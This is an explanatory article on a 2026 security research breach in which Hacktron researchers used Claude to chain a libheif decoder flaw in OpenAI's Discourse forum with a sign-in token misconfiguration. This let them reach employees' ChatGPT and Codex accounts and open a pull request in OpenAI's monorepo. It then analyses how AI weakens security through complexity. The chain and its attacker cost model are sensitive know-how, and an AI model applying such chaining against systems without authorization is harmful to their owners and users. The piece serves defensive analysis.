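# Hacktron's OpenAI breach and the limits of security through complexity

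## The breach in brief and the terms it involves

On July 25, 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through one of those accounts, reached the private repository that holds the company's internal code. They worked with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They got in through OpenAI's public help forum. A flaw in how the forum processed uploaded images gave them control of its server, and a second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, let them move from the forum to the accounts. They did this as security research. To prove they had access, they proposed one harmless change to the repository but did not read its code, and they reported their findings to OpenAI the same day. *Hacking OpenAI*, which the researchers wrote under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), gives the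 fullest account.

In October 2026, Dhiraj Sasidharan and Prashant Nair, group chief information security officer (CISO) of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, discussed the case in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News. They concluded that many organizations have relied, often without knowing it, on their systems having too many interacting parts for an attacker to understand in reasonable time, and that AI tools able to combine several flaws into one attack are weakening this protection.

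### The parties

Hacktron is a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Harsh Jaiswal led the work on OpenAI, alongside Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes another Hacktron finding, a flaw in OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, that let them control a user's tabs, watch the browsing live and capture the tokens that keep people logged in to other sites.

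Hacktron also sells security testing, so it gains from publicity about a break-in at a famous company. *Hacking OpenAI* appears on a site that offers services, prices and a button for booking a demonstration, and in the post Hacktron invites any business that accepts the affected image formats to get in touch. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* included a link to the post that still carried Hacktron's marketing labels, including "disclosure" and "openai-launch". A banner on Hacktron's site now says that OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find vulnerabilities.

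Companies with no reason to flatter Hacktron have acknowledged both flaws. OpenAI confirmed a fix for the flaw on its side and paid for the finding, and Discourse, which makes the forum software, published a security advisory with a patch. The claims about how quickly the work went and how much of it Claude did depend more on Hacktron's own account.

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, an AI program that reads, writes and changes software on a user's instructions. The break-in gave the researchers access to both, because anyone who took over an employee's account could also use that employee's Codex. OpenAI's programmers keep internal code in a monorepo, a single large repository shared by many projects. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes this repository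 as the vault for the core code of all the company's AI systems. The researchers call it only the internal monorepo, which is the safer description because they did not look through it.

The researchers used more than one version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) and *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (The Hacker News, 2026) both credit Opus 5, the newest version they used. The team began with an older version, Opus 4.8, which did the first inspection of the image-handling software.

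Discourse is a widely used program for running online forums, and the company that makes it has the same name. Some customers install the program on their own servers, while others, including OpenAI, pay Discourse to host their forums. The forum for OpenAI's users and staff carried OpenAI's name but ran on servers run by Discourse. Members could log in with a button marked "Sign in with OpenAI", which is why a flaw in the forum mattered to the rest of OpenAI.

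### The dates

The researchers began reviewing how the forum handled images on Thursday, July 23. Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on Saturday, July 25, they gained control of the forum's server. They sent OpenAI a first report a few hours later. Between 13:30 and 15:30, they entered employees' accounts, made their demonstration in the code repository, added these findings to the report, and stopped testing.

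Most of the coverage repeated the figure these dates give, "less than 72 hours" from first discovery to OpenAI's code. The figure is correct, but it covers only the time from finding a promising place to look to finishing a demonstration. rootxharsh and colleagues write that they had begun studying leading AI companies some months before, that they already understood OpenAI's services well when they picked the forum as a target, and that they had examined Discourse in the past and found it hard to attack. An attacker starting from nothing would also have had to make up for those earlier months, with or without an AI model.

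Hacktron's post is dated September 13, seven weeks after the event and well after both flaws had been fixed. *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed the three researchers and was the first news outlet to report the incident; wide coverage followed on September 18. Some headlines were imprecise. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) and a CBS News headline both describe an attack on ChatGPT, which a reader could take to mean that the researchers had broken into the chatbot as a whole, when they had taken over individual people's accounts. According to the researchers, anyone who logged in to the forum, whether or not they were an employee, could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts in the same way.

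### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. Suppose a dentist's booking site shows each appointment on a page whose address ends in the patient's number, and anyone who changes the last digit can see another patient's appointment. The site works normally for honest visitors, so the flaw may go unnoticed for years. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability. Here, a short script that tries every number and saves each page would be enough. Exploits are often much harder to make than this. Many flaws only crash a program, and an expert may need days or weeks to learn whether a particular crash can lead to anything worse.

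A vulnerability chain is two or more flaws used in sequence, so that each opens the way to the next. For example, a burglar might enter a garden shed with a broken padlock, find a ladder inside, and use it to reach an upstairs window left unlocked because it seemed out of reach. Someone who inspected only the shed or only the window would report a small problem. Organizations have difficulty with such chains because they tend to give different systems to different teams and rank flaws one at a time. In the Hacktron case, the shed was the forum and the window was OpenAI's login system, and a different company was responsible for each.

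The forum flaw gave the researchers remote code execution, which is the ability to run one's own commands on someone else's machine over a network. For example, a photo-printing shop might have a website where customers upload pictures. The shop's computer should only open each picture. If a customer can make a picture that causes the computer to run instructions hidden inside it, that customer can list the shop's files, copy its address book or switch the machine off from anywhere in the world. Security teams rank this kind of flaw among the most serious because an attacker who exploits it is no longer limited to what the website was built to do.

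The flaw was in one of Discourse's dependencies. A dependency is software written by others that a product needs in order to work, so a flaw in it can affect the product however careful the product's own programmers are. Dependencies often have dependencies of their own. Discourse passes certain photographs to a program called ImageMagick, which relies on a library called libheif to decode them. (A library is ready-made code for one job, in this case opening a photo format that many phones use.) Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini targeted a dependency because Discourse itself had proved difficult to attack. They have since traced libheif to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several frameworks that developers use to build websites.

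A backport is a fix copied from a newer version of a program into an older one still in use. Much of the world's server software is maintained this way because administrators dislike large upgrades, which can break things that work. The maintainers of Debian, a free operating system common on servers, keep older versions of programs in service and copy important repairs into them. If they leave out a repair, the old version looks maintained but the hole stays open, and anyone can look for it by comparing the old code with the newer version, where the repair is public. The copy of libheif on OpenAI's forum was missing some backports.

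Single sign-on (SSO) lets people use one login for several services. Clicking "Sign in with Google" on a newspaper's website is one example. Another is an office worker who logs in once each morning to use email, payroll and the holiday calendar. SSO helps security because people have fewer passwords to reuse or forget, and an employer can shut out a departing employee in one place. But each service has to handle the shared login carefully. If a weakness lets someone turn a session on a minor service into a session on an important one, the important service is only as safe as the minor one. OpenAI's login system had this kind of weakness.

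A connector is a link that lets an AI account act in another service, such as a code store or email. For example, a user must connect a chatbot to their calendar and mailbox before it can find a free hour next week and write to a colleague about lunch. The chatbot can then read and send email on the user's behalf, and so can anyone else who gets into the account. Programmers connect Codex to GitHub, where many companies store their code, so that the agent can work on it directly. The researchers used one such link, so they didn't need to break into GitHub. They told an employee's Codex to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before accepting, and sent it to OpenAI as harmless proof.

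A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, on conditions that set out what they may test. OpenAI takes such reports through a service called Bugcrowd, and Discourse uses a similar one, HackerOne. The researchers reported to both, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI has pointed out that the money was for the flaw on its own side and that its program expressly excluded tests against the forum, which the researchers had gone through to reach OpenAI. Press accounts that present the break-in as familiar, authorized work are therefore only partly right. Rao places it within a bug-hunting program, and International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) calls it part of security testing.

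Blast radius means everything an attacker can reach once one part of a system has been compromised. Security teams consider it separately from how likely a break-in is. On July 25, the blast radius of a help forum included employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and, through a connector, OpenAI's code on GitHub, well beyond the public posts and member details one would expect. The researchers say it could also have included Slack messages and email wherever an account holder had connected them, though they demonstrated this kind of access only on GitHub.

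## The argument that complexity no longer protects

Sasidharan and Nair used the break-in to argue that AI is eroding the protection that complexity provides, almost certainly in the discussion Gulf News published as "Techie tonic: How AI is exposing the limits of security through complexity". The newspaper grouped it with Pereira's *Who signs off when AI acts for you?*, an October 19, 2026 report on AI agents that act across company systems. Nair works for Airtel Africa, which sells phone service and mobile money in more than a dozen countries. A company like that runs the kind of sprawling systems the argument is about.

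The idea was already circulating. *Security Through Effort is Dead*, a short post on a site for software developers, describes an unspoken assumption in the field that once a system is large and complicated enough, finding a critical flaw in it takes more effort than almost any attacker will put in.

The thesis bundles several claims together. Taken apart, as an analysis and not as a record of either speaker's words, the reasoning runs like this:

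1. Many organizations are safer in practice than their software deserves, because an attacker needs a great deal of labor to map how their systems fit together.
2. AI tools cut that labor.
3. Therefore the protection shrinks, even where nobody has introduced a new flaw.

Working out how to attack a complex system is mostly reading and trying things out. A hospital, for example, may have bought its booking site, laboratory system, payroll and door locks from different suppliers over twenty years. An attacker who gets into the booking site has to work out which other systems accept its messages, which versions they run, which of them share an administrator's password, and whether a flaw in one can be used against another. Nobody at the hospital may ever have written this down. TechFinitive's *The AI reality check* points out that attackers rarely stop at a single system. An AI tool is useful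 to them largely because it can quickly work out how systems are already related.

Few people dispute that AI reduces this work. Breck-McKye (2026) writes in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that hackers and researchers can now find complicated exploits within hours. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an operator whose AI pipeline writes, tests and launches exploits for published flaws against tens of thousands of targets during a lunch break. Both are opinion pieces, and Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, presents this attack more as an illustration than as a documented case. But OpenAI sees the same trend. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* opens with the statement that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity.

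Pereira reports that attempted attacks on the United Arab Emirates' infrastructure rose from between 90,000 and 200,000 a day early in 2026 to more than 800,000, according to the country's Cyber Security Council. The Council's head, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, says AI has accelerated attacks dramatically. The rise fits the argument, since one would expect more attempts if each took less effort. But counts like this usually include a great many automated probes that don't involve mapping a system, and the Council logged only 128 confirmed incidents, so the figure is weak evidence about complex systems in particular.

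A system can become less safe without anyone breaking it or adding something faulty. People tend to overlook this, which makes the conclusion less obvious than the premises. A lock that takes twenty minutes to pick is good enough on a street where burglars give up after ten. If a shop starts selling a tool that opens it in two minutes, every house with that lock becomes less safe, even though the locks haven't changed.

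Something similar happened in October 2026 to PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of the world's websites. The security firm Wiz published a way to run arbitrary code on any PHP site and, according to Breck-McKye, emphasized the ability of AI tools to find exploits beyond human skill. Two days later, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems* that the PHP bugs OpenAI's models had discovered that week had existed for more than a decade. The difficulty of finding such flaws had protected websites until October, when they lost that protection. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that decades of human-written code across the whole field are proving to be full of bugs, because people deployed software throughout society faster than they learned to understand it.

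However, PHP is a single program that anyone can download. Sasidharan and Nair's thesis is about whole organizations, whose internal connections an outsider can't simply read.

### Complexity, obscurity and defense in depth

The security through complexity that Sasidharan and Nair describe is easy to confuse with security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system is built. A company relies on obscurity if it puts its administration page at a web address nobody would guess and sets no password. The page may be very simple, and it has no protection once the address leaks.

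The software on OpenAI's forum shows the opposite combination, because it is complex but not secret. Anyone can read the source code of Discourse, ImageMagick and libheif, and could for years before July 2026. The researchers had to understand a great deal of code, but they didn't have to uncover a secret design.

The standard objection to obscurity goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, published in 1883 by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist teaching in Paris. Kerckhoffs set six requirements for an army's cipher. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Many people in an army have to know how the cipher works, so the enemy will eventually learn it too. An army can't easily replace its whole system every time this happens, but it can change the key, so only the key should have to stay secret.

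Kerckhoffs did accept ciphers protected only by the labor of breaking them. Another of his six requirements is that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory, so one that would take an enemy a thousand years to break is good enough. Modern encryption rests on the same idea. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing it remains hopeless even if each guess takes a hundredth of the effort. The designers chose that number, anyone can calculate it, and adding one bit doubles it. Nobody chose or measured how hard the hospital's network is to understand, so a hundredfold cut in the effort each step takes may be enough for an attacker to get in.

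Defense in depth means having several barriers, each meant to hold if another fails. It also differs from complexity, although both involve many parts. A bank might ask for a password, then for a code from the customer's phone, and then telephone the customer before any large transfer. A thief who knows about all three checks still has to get past each one. If the bank also keeps three customer databases because it bought two rivals and never merged their systems, the thief has more to learn but needs to break into only one of them, so the extra databases make the bank less secure.

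One can tell the three apart by imagining that the attacker has a complete and accurate plan of the system. Obscurity would no longer protect it, and neither would complexity, which protects a system only because the plan takes work to draw. A sound barrier would still hold. AI tools do not give anyone a perfect plan, but they make a rough one easier to draw, and that is enough to weaken both obscurity and complexity.

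Organizations often buy complexity when they think they are buying defense in depth. Alexander Värä, a director at the software company SoftwareOne, argued in July 2026 that the problem is often too much security of the wrong kind. SoftwareOne has its own security business, but the point holds regardless. Security products are themselves software, with logins, dependencies and flaws, and they usually need wide access to the systems they watch, so each added product can create a new way in as well as a new barrier.

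### Two older warnings

Computer scientists warned against complexity long before AI tools could exploit it. The classic text is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. One of their design principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. They reasoned that normal use does not reveal errors that open an unwanted way in, as with the dentist's booking site. Somebody has to check the code line by line to find them, which is only feasible if the design is small.

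Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the work factor, an idea they borrowed from physical security. A designer should compare the effort needed to get around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a password of four letters, which allows 456,976 combinations. This may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, who would need about 53 days of nonstop typing to try them all at ten seconds a guess. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

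They had doubts about how far the principle applied. With many protections, they noted, an attacker has no list of combinations to try and can only wait for an accident or search for a mistake in how the system was built. Nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take, yet security through complexity depends entirely on that search taking a long time. An organization that relies on it doesn't know how strong its protection is and may not notice when that strength changes.

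Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, called complexity the worst enemy of security in his 1999 essay *A Plea for Simplicity*. More code contains more bugs, and more connections give a bug in one part of a system more ways to affect other parts. A complex system is also harder for anyone to analyze, including its owners.

Complexity may never have protected anyone, because a system's owners also have to understand it, and they have to do so every day. Breck-McKye quotes Axel Rischin, a former Microsoft engineer, on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where the company has reportedly covered its accumulated problems with layers of automatic repair scripts and a growing on-call team. Breck-McKye reads this as describing a system that nobody can understand as a whole. It is one former employee's criticism, but if it is even partly right, an attacker and an Azure engineer would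 face much the same obstacle. Complexity can only have been a net protection where it discouraged attackers more than defenders, which depends on what an attack costs and what it brings in.

### A simple cost model

An attack pays when the value of the target times the chance of success exceeds the cost. Writing V for the value, p for the chance and C for the cost:

V × p > C

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker sees 500 candidate paths through a company's systems and has to check them all. At $200 each, roughly what an hour or two of a specialist's time might cost, the search costs $100,000. At $2 each, it costs $1,000. If the attacker estimates a one-in-ten chance that one of the paths is open, a successful breach had to be worth more than $1 million to justify the search at the old price. At the new price, it only has to be worth more than $10,000. A regional chain of dental practices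 that no serious attacker would have bothered with is now a reasonable target, even though its code has not changed.

That example holds the number of open paths fixed, but complexity also changes that number. Suppose, again for illustration, that each pair of components has a 1 in 10,000 chance of combining into an open path, independently of the other pairs. Twenty components form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), so the chance that at least one pair is open is 1 − 0.9999¹⁹⁰, or about 2%. Two hundred components form 19,900 pairs, about a hundred times as many, which raises the chance to about 86%.

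Complexity thus makes searching more expensive but also creates more open paths to find. AI lowers the cost of searching without closing any of those paths. Combining the two examples shows how this affects the decision of an attacker who checks pairs one at a time, stops at the first open path, and earns $500,000 for getting in.

| Illustrative case, target worth $500,000 | 20 components | 200 components |
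|---|---|---|
| Pairs that might combine | 190 | 19,900 |
| Chance of at least one open path | about 2% | about 86% |
| Average cost of the search at $200 a check | about $38,000 | about $1.7 million |
| Average cost of the search at $2 a check | about $380 | about $17,000 |
| Attacker's average result at $200 a check | loss of $28,000 | loss of $1.3 million |
| Attacker's average result at $2 a check | gain of $9,000 | gain of $414,000 |

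At $200 a check, attacking either system is a bad bet, and the larger one is much worse. If the cost falls to $2, both become good bets and the larger one becomes much the better target, so its size, which used to deter attackers, now attracts them.

The algebra behind this is short. Call the price of one check c and the chance that any one pair is open q. An attacker who stops at the first success makes p ÷ q checks on average, and so spends c × p ÷ q. The attack pays when V × p is greater than that. Since p appears on both sides it cancels, which leaves:

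V > c ÷ q

The value a target must have before an attacker can expect a profit doesn't depend on its number of components. At $200 a check, that threshold is $2 million, and at $2 a check it is $20,000, whether the target has 20 components or 200. While the target is worth less than the threshold, each extra component adds to the attacker's expected loss and so discourages an attack. Once cheaper checks have pushed the threshold below the target's value, each extra component adds to the expected gain and makes an attack more attractive.

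Some deterrents to an attacker, such as the risk of prison or the trouble of turning stolen data into money, do not shrink as AI gets cheaper. If they add a fixed $50,000 to the cost of every attempt, they protect simple systems far better than complex ones. At $2 a check, the system with 20 components must now be worth about $2.7 million before an attack pays, because the attacker will nearly always spend the $50,000 and find nothing. The system with 200 components only has to be worth about $78,000.

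The model leaves out a lot. Nobody knows the real value of q for any company, and it surely differs from one pair to the next. Real components share libraries and administrators, so open paths come in clusters. Some large systems would then have several open paths and others none, so 86% is probably too high. Attackers also start with the likeliest places instead of checking at random, which lowers their costs whatever the price of a check. But some chains need three flaws, which raises costs because 200 components form more than 1.3 million groups of three.

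The risk also depends more on how the components connect than on how many there are, so an organization can be large without having the kind of complexity that makes it vulnerable. If the 200 components are split into ten groups of 20, with nothing passing between the groups, only 1,900 pairs can combine and the chance of an open path falls from 86% to about 17%.

### Whether anyone relies on complexity

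Hardly any security executives would call complexity a defense. In Cloudflare's *IT complexity may be your greatest security risk*, 86% of the people surveyed agreed that complexity makes their organization more vulnerable. According to GSMA's *MWC25 blog*, Helmut Reisinger of Palo Alto Networks told a 2025 industry meeting that 52% of top executives call complexity the greatest barrier to cybersecurity. Dor (2024), the chief technology officer of Check Point, wrote for the World Economic Forum that complexity reduces visibility and leaves organizations more open to human error and attack. All three companies sell security products, and Dor recommends consolidating tools into a single platform, so they have a reason to describe complexity as a problem. Still, so many of their customers probably wouldn't agree if they thought of complexity as an asset.

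The one real exception is makers of games and banking apps, who often run their programs through an obfuscator, a tool that deliberately tangles code so that people who want to copy it or cheat need longer to understand it. These companies know that obfuscation only delays such people, and they have reason to expect the delay to shrink as AI tools get better at untangling code.

Everywhere else, the premise has to be that people rely on complexity without knowing it, which is harder to show. The evidence would be decisions that make sense only if nobody ever combines the separate weaknesses. Ellis describes a Windows XP machine still running at an airport because nobody has updated the software that connects it to the systems around it, and that software depends on something older than the iPhone. A security team that puts off a repair because an attacker could reach the flaw only from inside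 the network is similarly relying on nobody combining that flaw with a way in. The people involved may be short of time or money, and complexity can be their only protection even if they don't believe in it.

But the lack of an attack does not prove that complexity prevented one. Perhaps nobody was interested in the airport's machine. Attackers also have easier methods than mapping a network, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. In Cloudflare's survey, 41% of respondents had suffered a breach in the past year, which suggests that any protection they got from complexity was incomplete. The premise is more convincing if it is narrowed to say that complexity has protected ordinary organizations from patient, tailored attacks like Hacktron's, which used to be worth the effort only against the richest targets.

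### Where no path exists

If an organization has no open path, p is zero and V × p cannot exceed even a very small cost, so a lower search cost does not help the attacker. A better tool only helps the attacker find this out and move on sooner. The argument therefore applies to organizations that have open paths and depend on nobody finding them, and it is no reason to give up on defense in general.

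An organization can rarely establish which kind it is, for reasons Saxe (2026) gives in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*. Modern programs are parts of larger systems that nobody can observe completely. These systems are spread over several organizations that do not show each other their code, so nobody can verify the whole without dangerous simplifications. Written specifications also never capture everything that people want a program to do and not do. OpenAI's forum is a small example, since neither Discourse nor OpenAI controlled the whole chain.

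Saxe is writing about defenders, but outsiders face the same obstacles. An AI model can read all of a public codebase such as libheif's, but not a bank's private code or the agreement that gives the bank's payroll supplier access to its network. To learn about those, an attacker has to probe live systems, which is slower and may set off an alarm. Saxe also separates easy security bugs, which someone can find without knowing what the software is for or who should be allowed to do what, from hard ones. The effort needed to check for flaws has therefore probably fallen most for widely used public software, and less for private arrangements that only insiders understand. Most large organizations build private arrangements on top of public software, so an attacker can use an easily found flaw in the public part to get a first look at the private one.

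## How an image upload led to OpenAI's internal code

Hacktron's researchers took this kind of route into OpenAI. The first half of their attack went through forum software that anyone can download, so they could practice on a copy on their own machines. The second half went through OpenAI's login system, which outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers suspected a weakness there but had to take over the forum before they could check.

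rootxharsh and colleagues divide the attack into nine links, from the program that decodes a photograph to the repositories that hold OpenAI's code. Only two flaws connect them, one in the photo decoder and one in OpenAI's sign-in system. The remaining parts mostly did what their owners had built them to do, so inspecting them one at a time would have turned up little.

Engineers say that one part of a system trusts another if it accepts what the other sends without checking it. For each link, the table lists what it trusted and what went wrong.

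| Link | Who looked after it | What it trusted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. libheif, the photo decoder | The company struktur AG, with outside contributors | Its own handling of any file, however odd | Some files made it write outside its own memory |
| 2. Debian, the operating system | The volunteers of the Debian project | libheif's developers to label security repairs | It kept a version without the repair |
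| 3. ImageMagick, the picture converter | The ImageMagick project | libheif to decode safely | It passed the harmful file on |
| 4. Discourse, the forum software | The company Discourse | ImageMagick and Debian's packages | It sent one photo format straight to the decoder |
| 5. OpenAI's forum | Discourse ran the server, OpenAI supplied the login | The Discourse software | The researchers took control of the server |
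| 6. OpenAI's sign-in system | OpenAI | The forum to keep members' logins safe | Logins for the forum also worked elsewhere |
| 7. ChatGPT and Codex accounts | OpenAI | Any valid login | The researchers got in as employees |
| 8. GitHub, the code-hosting service | GitHub ran it, OpenAI controlled access to its code | Codex to act for the employee | Nothing of its own |
| 9. OpenAI's internal repositories | OpenAI | Employees' accounts | They received a stranger's proposal as an employee's |

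### The photo format that took another route

libheif opens photographs in HEIF, the format that iPhones use by default, and in a related format called AVIF. Both formats compress pictures efficiently, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Libheif uncompressed codec lacks bounds check leading to application crash* (2026), a January warning about a different flaw in the same library. That earlier flaw let a malicious picture crash the program that opened it. People who followed such warnings therefore knew six months before the break-in that libheif could mishandle hostile files.

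Decoders are difficult to write safely. A compressed photograph is a set of instructions for rebuilding a picture, including its size and layout. The decoder uses these details to set aside memory, then fills that memory with pixels. If it miscalculates on an unusual file, it can write past the end of that space, into memory where the program keeps other data. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow. The heap is the memory that a program sets aside as it runs.

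Most overflows only crash a program, but a carefully prepared one can give an attacker control of it. A restaurant that writes each table's order in its own column on a whiteboard has a similar weakness. If an order is too long, it runs into the next column, and the kitchen cooks whatever it finds there. Usually the result is nonsense and the kitchen stops. But a customer who knows exactly how wide the columns are could word an order so that the overrun reads as a sensible instruction for another table.

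libheif's developers changed the faulty code in 2025, but they did not record the change as a security fix. This mattered because of the second link, Debian, which supplied the operating system underneath the forum. As Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) reports, neither Debian 12 nor its successor, Debian 13, had received the backport, and Discourse had built its software package on Debian 12. The forum was running libheif 1.19.7, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*.

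Trent calls this a failure of patch hygiene and wants maintainers to backport security fixes even if the original developers forgot to label them. That is sound advice for a company that depends on a handful of libraries, but it is much harder for Debian, whose volunteers look after tens of thousands of packages and mostly copy the fixes that developers have marked as important. To catch this one, somebody would have had to read an ordinary-looking change to a photo library and recognize the flaw it fixed. The fix was public for about a year, and all that protected the forum was the effort of comparing the two versions, which the researchers had Claude do.

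The public records of the flaw are also confusing. Discourse's advisory calls it CVE-2026-32882, its number in a shared catalogue of known software flaws. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes a mistake that makes libheif read past the end of its memory, by up to 3,123 bytes for one small picture, which can crash a program or leak data stored next to the picture. Cybersecurity Help's *Out-of-bounds read in libheif* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of flaws, rated the problem "medium" in May and listed no public exploit, but in July Discourse scored the danger to its forums at 8.8 out of 10.

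These descriptions don't fully match. rootxharsh and colleagues describe a flaw that let them both read and write memory, in code that the developers had changed the year before. The catalogue entry mentions only reading and covers every version up to 1.21.2. Antipov (2026), in *Claude помог взломать OpenAI за 72 часа*, a report on the Russian security site SecurityLab, says only that the catalogued flaw is related. It may be a separate bug in the same decoder, or whoever wrote the entry may have recognised only part of what the bug allowed. Either way, an administrator who looked it up in June would have expected crashes and small leaks and had little reason to hurry.

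ImageMagick, the third link, converts pictures between formats and works with whatever libheif returns. The researchers did not need a flaw in ImageMagick itself. A program that opens many formats has the weaknesses of every decoder it uses, so a website that installs ImageMagick to shrink ordinary pictures may also get a HEIF decoder that nobody there has thought about.

The fourth link, Discourse, controlled which uploads reached that decoder. It normally checked uploaded pictures with a tool called FastImage. FastImage did not support HEIF, so Discourse passed those files to ImageMagick for conversion, and a stranger's file went directly into libheif. Conversion is useful to a forum because many members expect to post photographs from their iPhones, and it lets people with other devices see them.

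Discourse also distributes its forum as a container, a package that holds a program together with the parts of the operating system it needs. An administrator who updates Discourse through the forum's web page gets newer forum software but may keep the old, vulnerable libheif decoder, and could reasonably believe that the forum is safe. Discourse therefore advised people who run their own forums to rebuild the whole container.

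Early on July 25, the researchers used a specially prepared image to gain remote code execution on OpenAI's forum, the fifth link, along with administrator rights. Bradbury (2026) points out in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the flaw was not specific to OpenAI. With the same control over another company's forum, an intruder could have read private messages, copied members' email addresses and posted under other people's names. That would be serious, but the damage would mostly be limited to the forum.

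### The forum login that opened ChatGPT

The sixth link, OpenAI's sign-in system, made the consequences much worse. When a member clicks "Sign in with OpenAI", the forum sends their browser to OpenAI, which checks who they are. The forum then receives a token, a long string of characters that identifies the member from then on, so they don't have to type a password on every page. Anyone who copies the token can pass for the member until it expires or OpenAI cancels it. A sign-in system therefore has to limit where each token works, so that a token for the forum works only there.

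The researchers found members' tokens on the forum's server, and the tokens also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report. Antipov says the tokens gave far broader rights in OpenAI's other services than they should have. The researchers call the flaw a misconfiguration, which suggests a wrong setting more than a mistake in the code.

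Suppose a hotel lets an outside company run its gym. The hotel gives the gym a card for each guest who signs up, to confirm that the guest is staying there. But the hotel makes these cards on the same machine as its room keys, and each one also opens the guest's room. Nobody notices, because the gym's staff have no reason to try the cards on the room doors. A thief who breaks into the gym's desk can then enter the room of every guest who has ever signed up.

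Once they had signed in, the forum's members could do nothing to prevent this, and the attack did not require them to click on a bad link or reveal a password. Bradbury notes that the flaw potentially affected a large number of accounts, since OpenAI uses the forum for community support. The forum software did not cause this exposure. Trent stresses that an attacker who took over any other service attached to the same login would have obtained the same access, whether or not OpenAI ran it.

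rootxharsh and colleagues write that they already had reason to think the forum's login could lead further into OpenAI, so they can't have been entirely surprised when the tokens worked on ChatGPT, though the *Journal* reports that they were surprised. They write that they needed control of a service such as the forum to test the idea, which took them to Discourse and then to the software it depended on. They planned the attack more or less backward, starting with a suspicion about the sixth link and working toward the first. A defender who starts from a list of known flaws in photo decoders would be unlikely to find the same chain.

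The decoder flaw and the sign-in flaw each made the other more dangerous. Control of the forum's server would have been much less useful to an attacker if its tokens had worked only on the forum. Discourse's score of 8.8 could not reflect this, because Discourse was rating the danger to forums in general and could not know what one customer's tokens would give access to. The tokens, in turn, did no harm until someone broke into the server. An OpenAI engineer who noticed their broad rights in June might therefore have defensibly, but wrongly, ranked the problem below others that an outsider could exploit immediately.

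### From an employee's Codex to a pull request

ChatGPT and Codex, the seventh link, accepted the tokens as they would have accepted the employees' own logins, which let the researchers into several employees' accounts. One of these employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's organization on GitHub, the eighth link. GitHub worked correctly throughout. Its records showed that an employee with access to the code had authorized Codex, and nothing in Codex's routine request indicated that someone else was giving the instructions.

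The researchers told Codex to propose a change to a README, a text file that explains a project to programmers. The proposal, which nobody accepted, appeared as pull request number 1,186,742 in OpenAI's monorepo, one of the internal repositories that make up the ninth link. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and problem reports in a single sequence, so people and programs at OpenAI had apparently opened more than a million before this one. A hostile proposal would have been one among many, though somebody would still have had to approve it.

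A pull request makes good evidence because OpenAI's staff could look it up and confirm that it came from an employee's account. It shows that the researchers could propose a change, but not that they could alter the software OpenAI runs. Trent calls it a demonstrated write path into the monorepo, which is accurate only if writing includes adding a proposal for others to review. The greater danger was that an intruder would read the code, which does not require a reviewer's approval. According to the *Journal*, the researchers could read the monorepo's files through ChatGPT.

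The monorepo holds algorithmic secrets, including methods that make OpenAI's models run faster and more efficiently, people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the *Journal*. It probably does not hold the models' weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Without them, a competitor who copied the repository would have learned a lot about how OpenAI builds its products but would still have had to train a model.

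The researchers designed their demonstration to avoid learning anything sensitive, so they could not tell the *Journal* exactly what the repository was for. But OpenAI reviewed its GitHub activity and found what it called limited reading of metadata and code changes in private repositories. Metadata is information about files, such as their names, authors and dates. CBS News reports that the researchers obtained key data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code.

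These accounts are compatible. A coding agent normally has to find a repository and open the relevant file before it can propose a change, and each step leaves a trace that reviewers would later count as reading. But OpenAI's mention of code changes means that some code may also have passed through the session. The researchers could have taken much more, and their statement that they did not read the code is a good description of what they intended, but it does not establish that they saw no code.

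### The reports and the repairs

rootxharsh and colleagues published a detailed timeline, with the events of July 25 in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 25, 05:00–06:00 | The researchers gained control of the forum's server |
| July 25, 08:00–10:00 | They sent OpenAI a first report through Bugcrowd |
| July 25, 13:30–15:30 | They entered employees' accounts, opened the pull request, updated the report and stopped testing |
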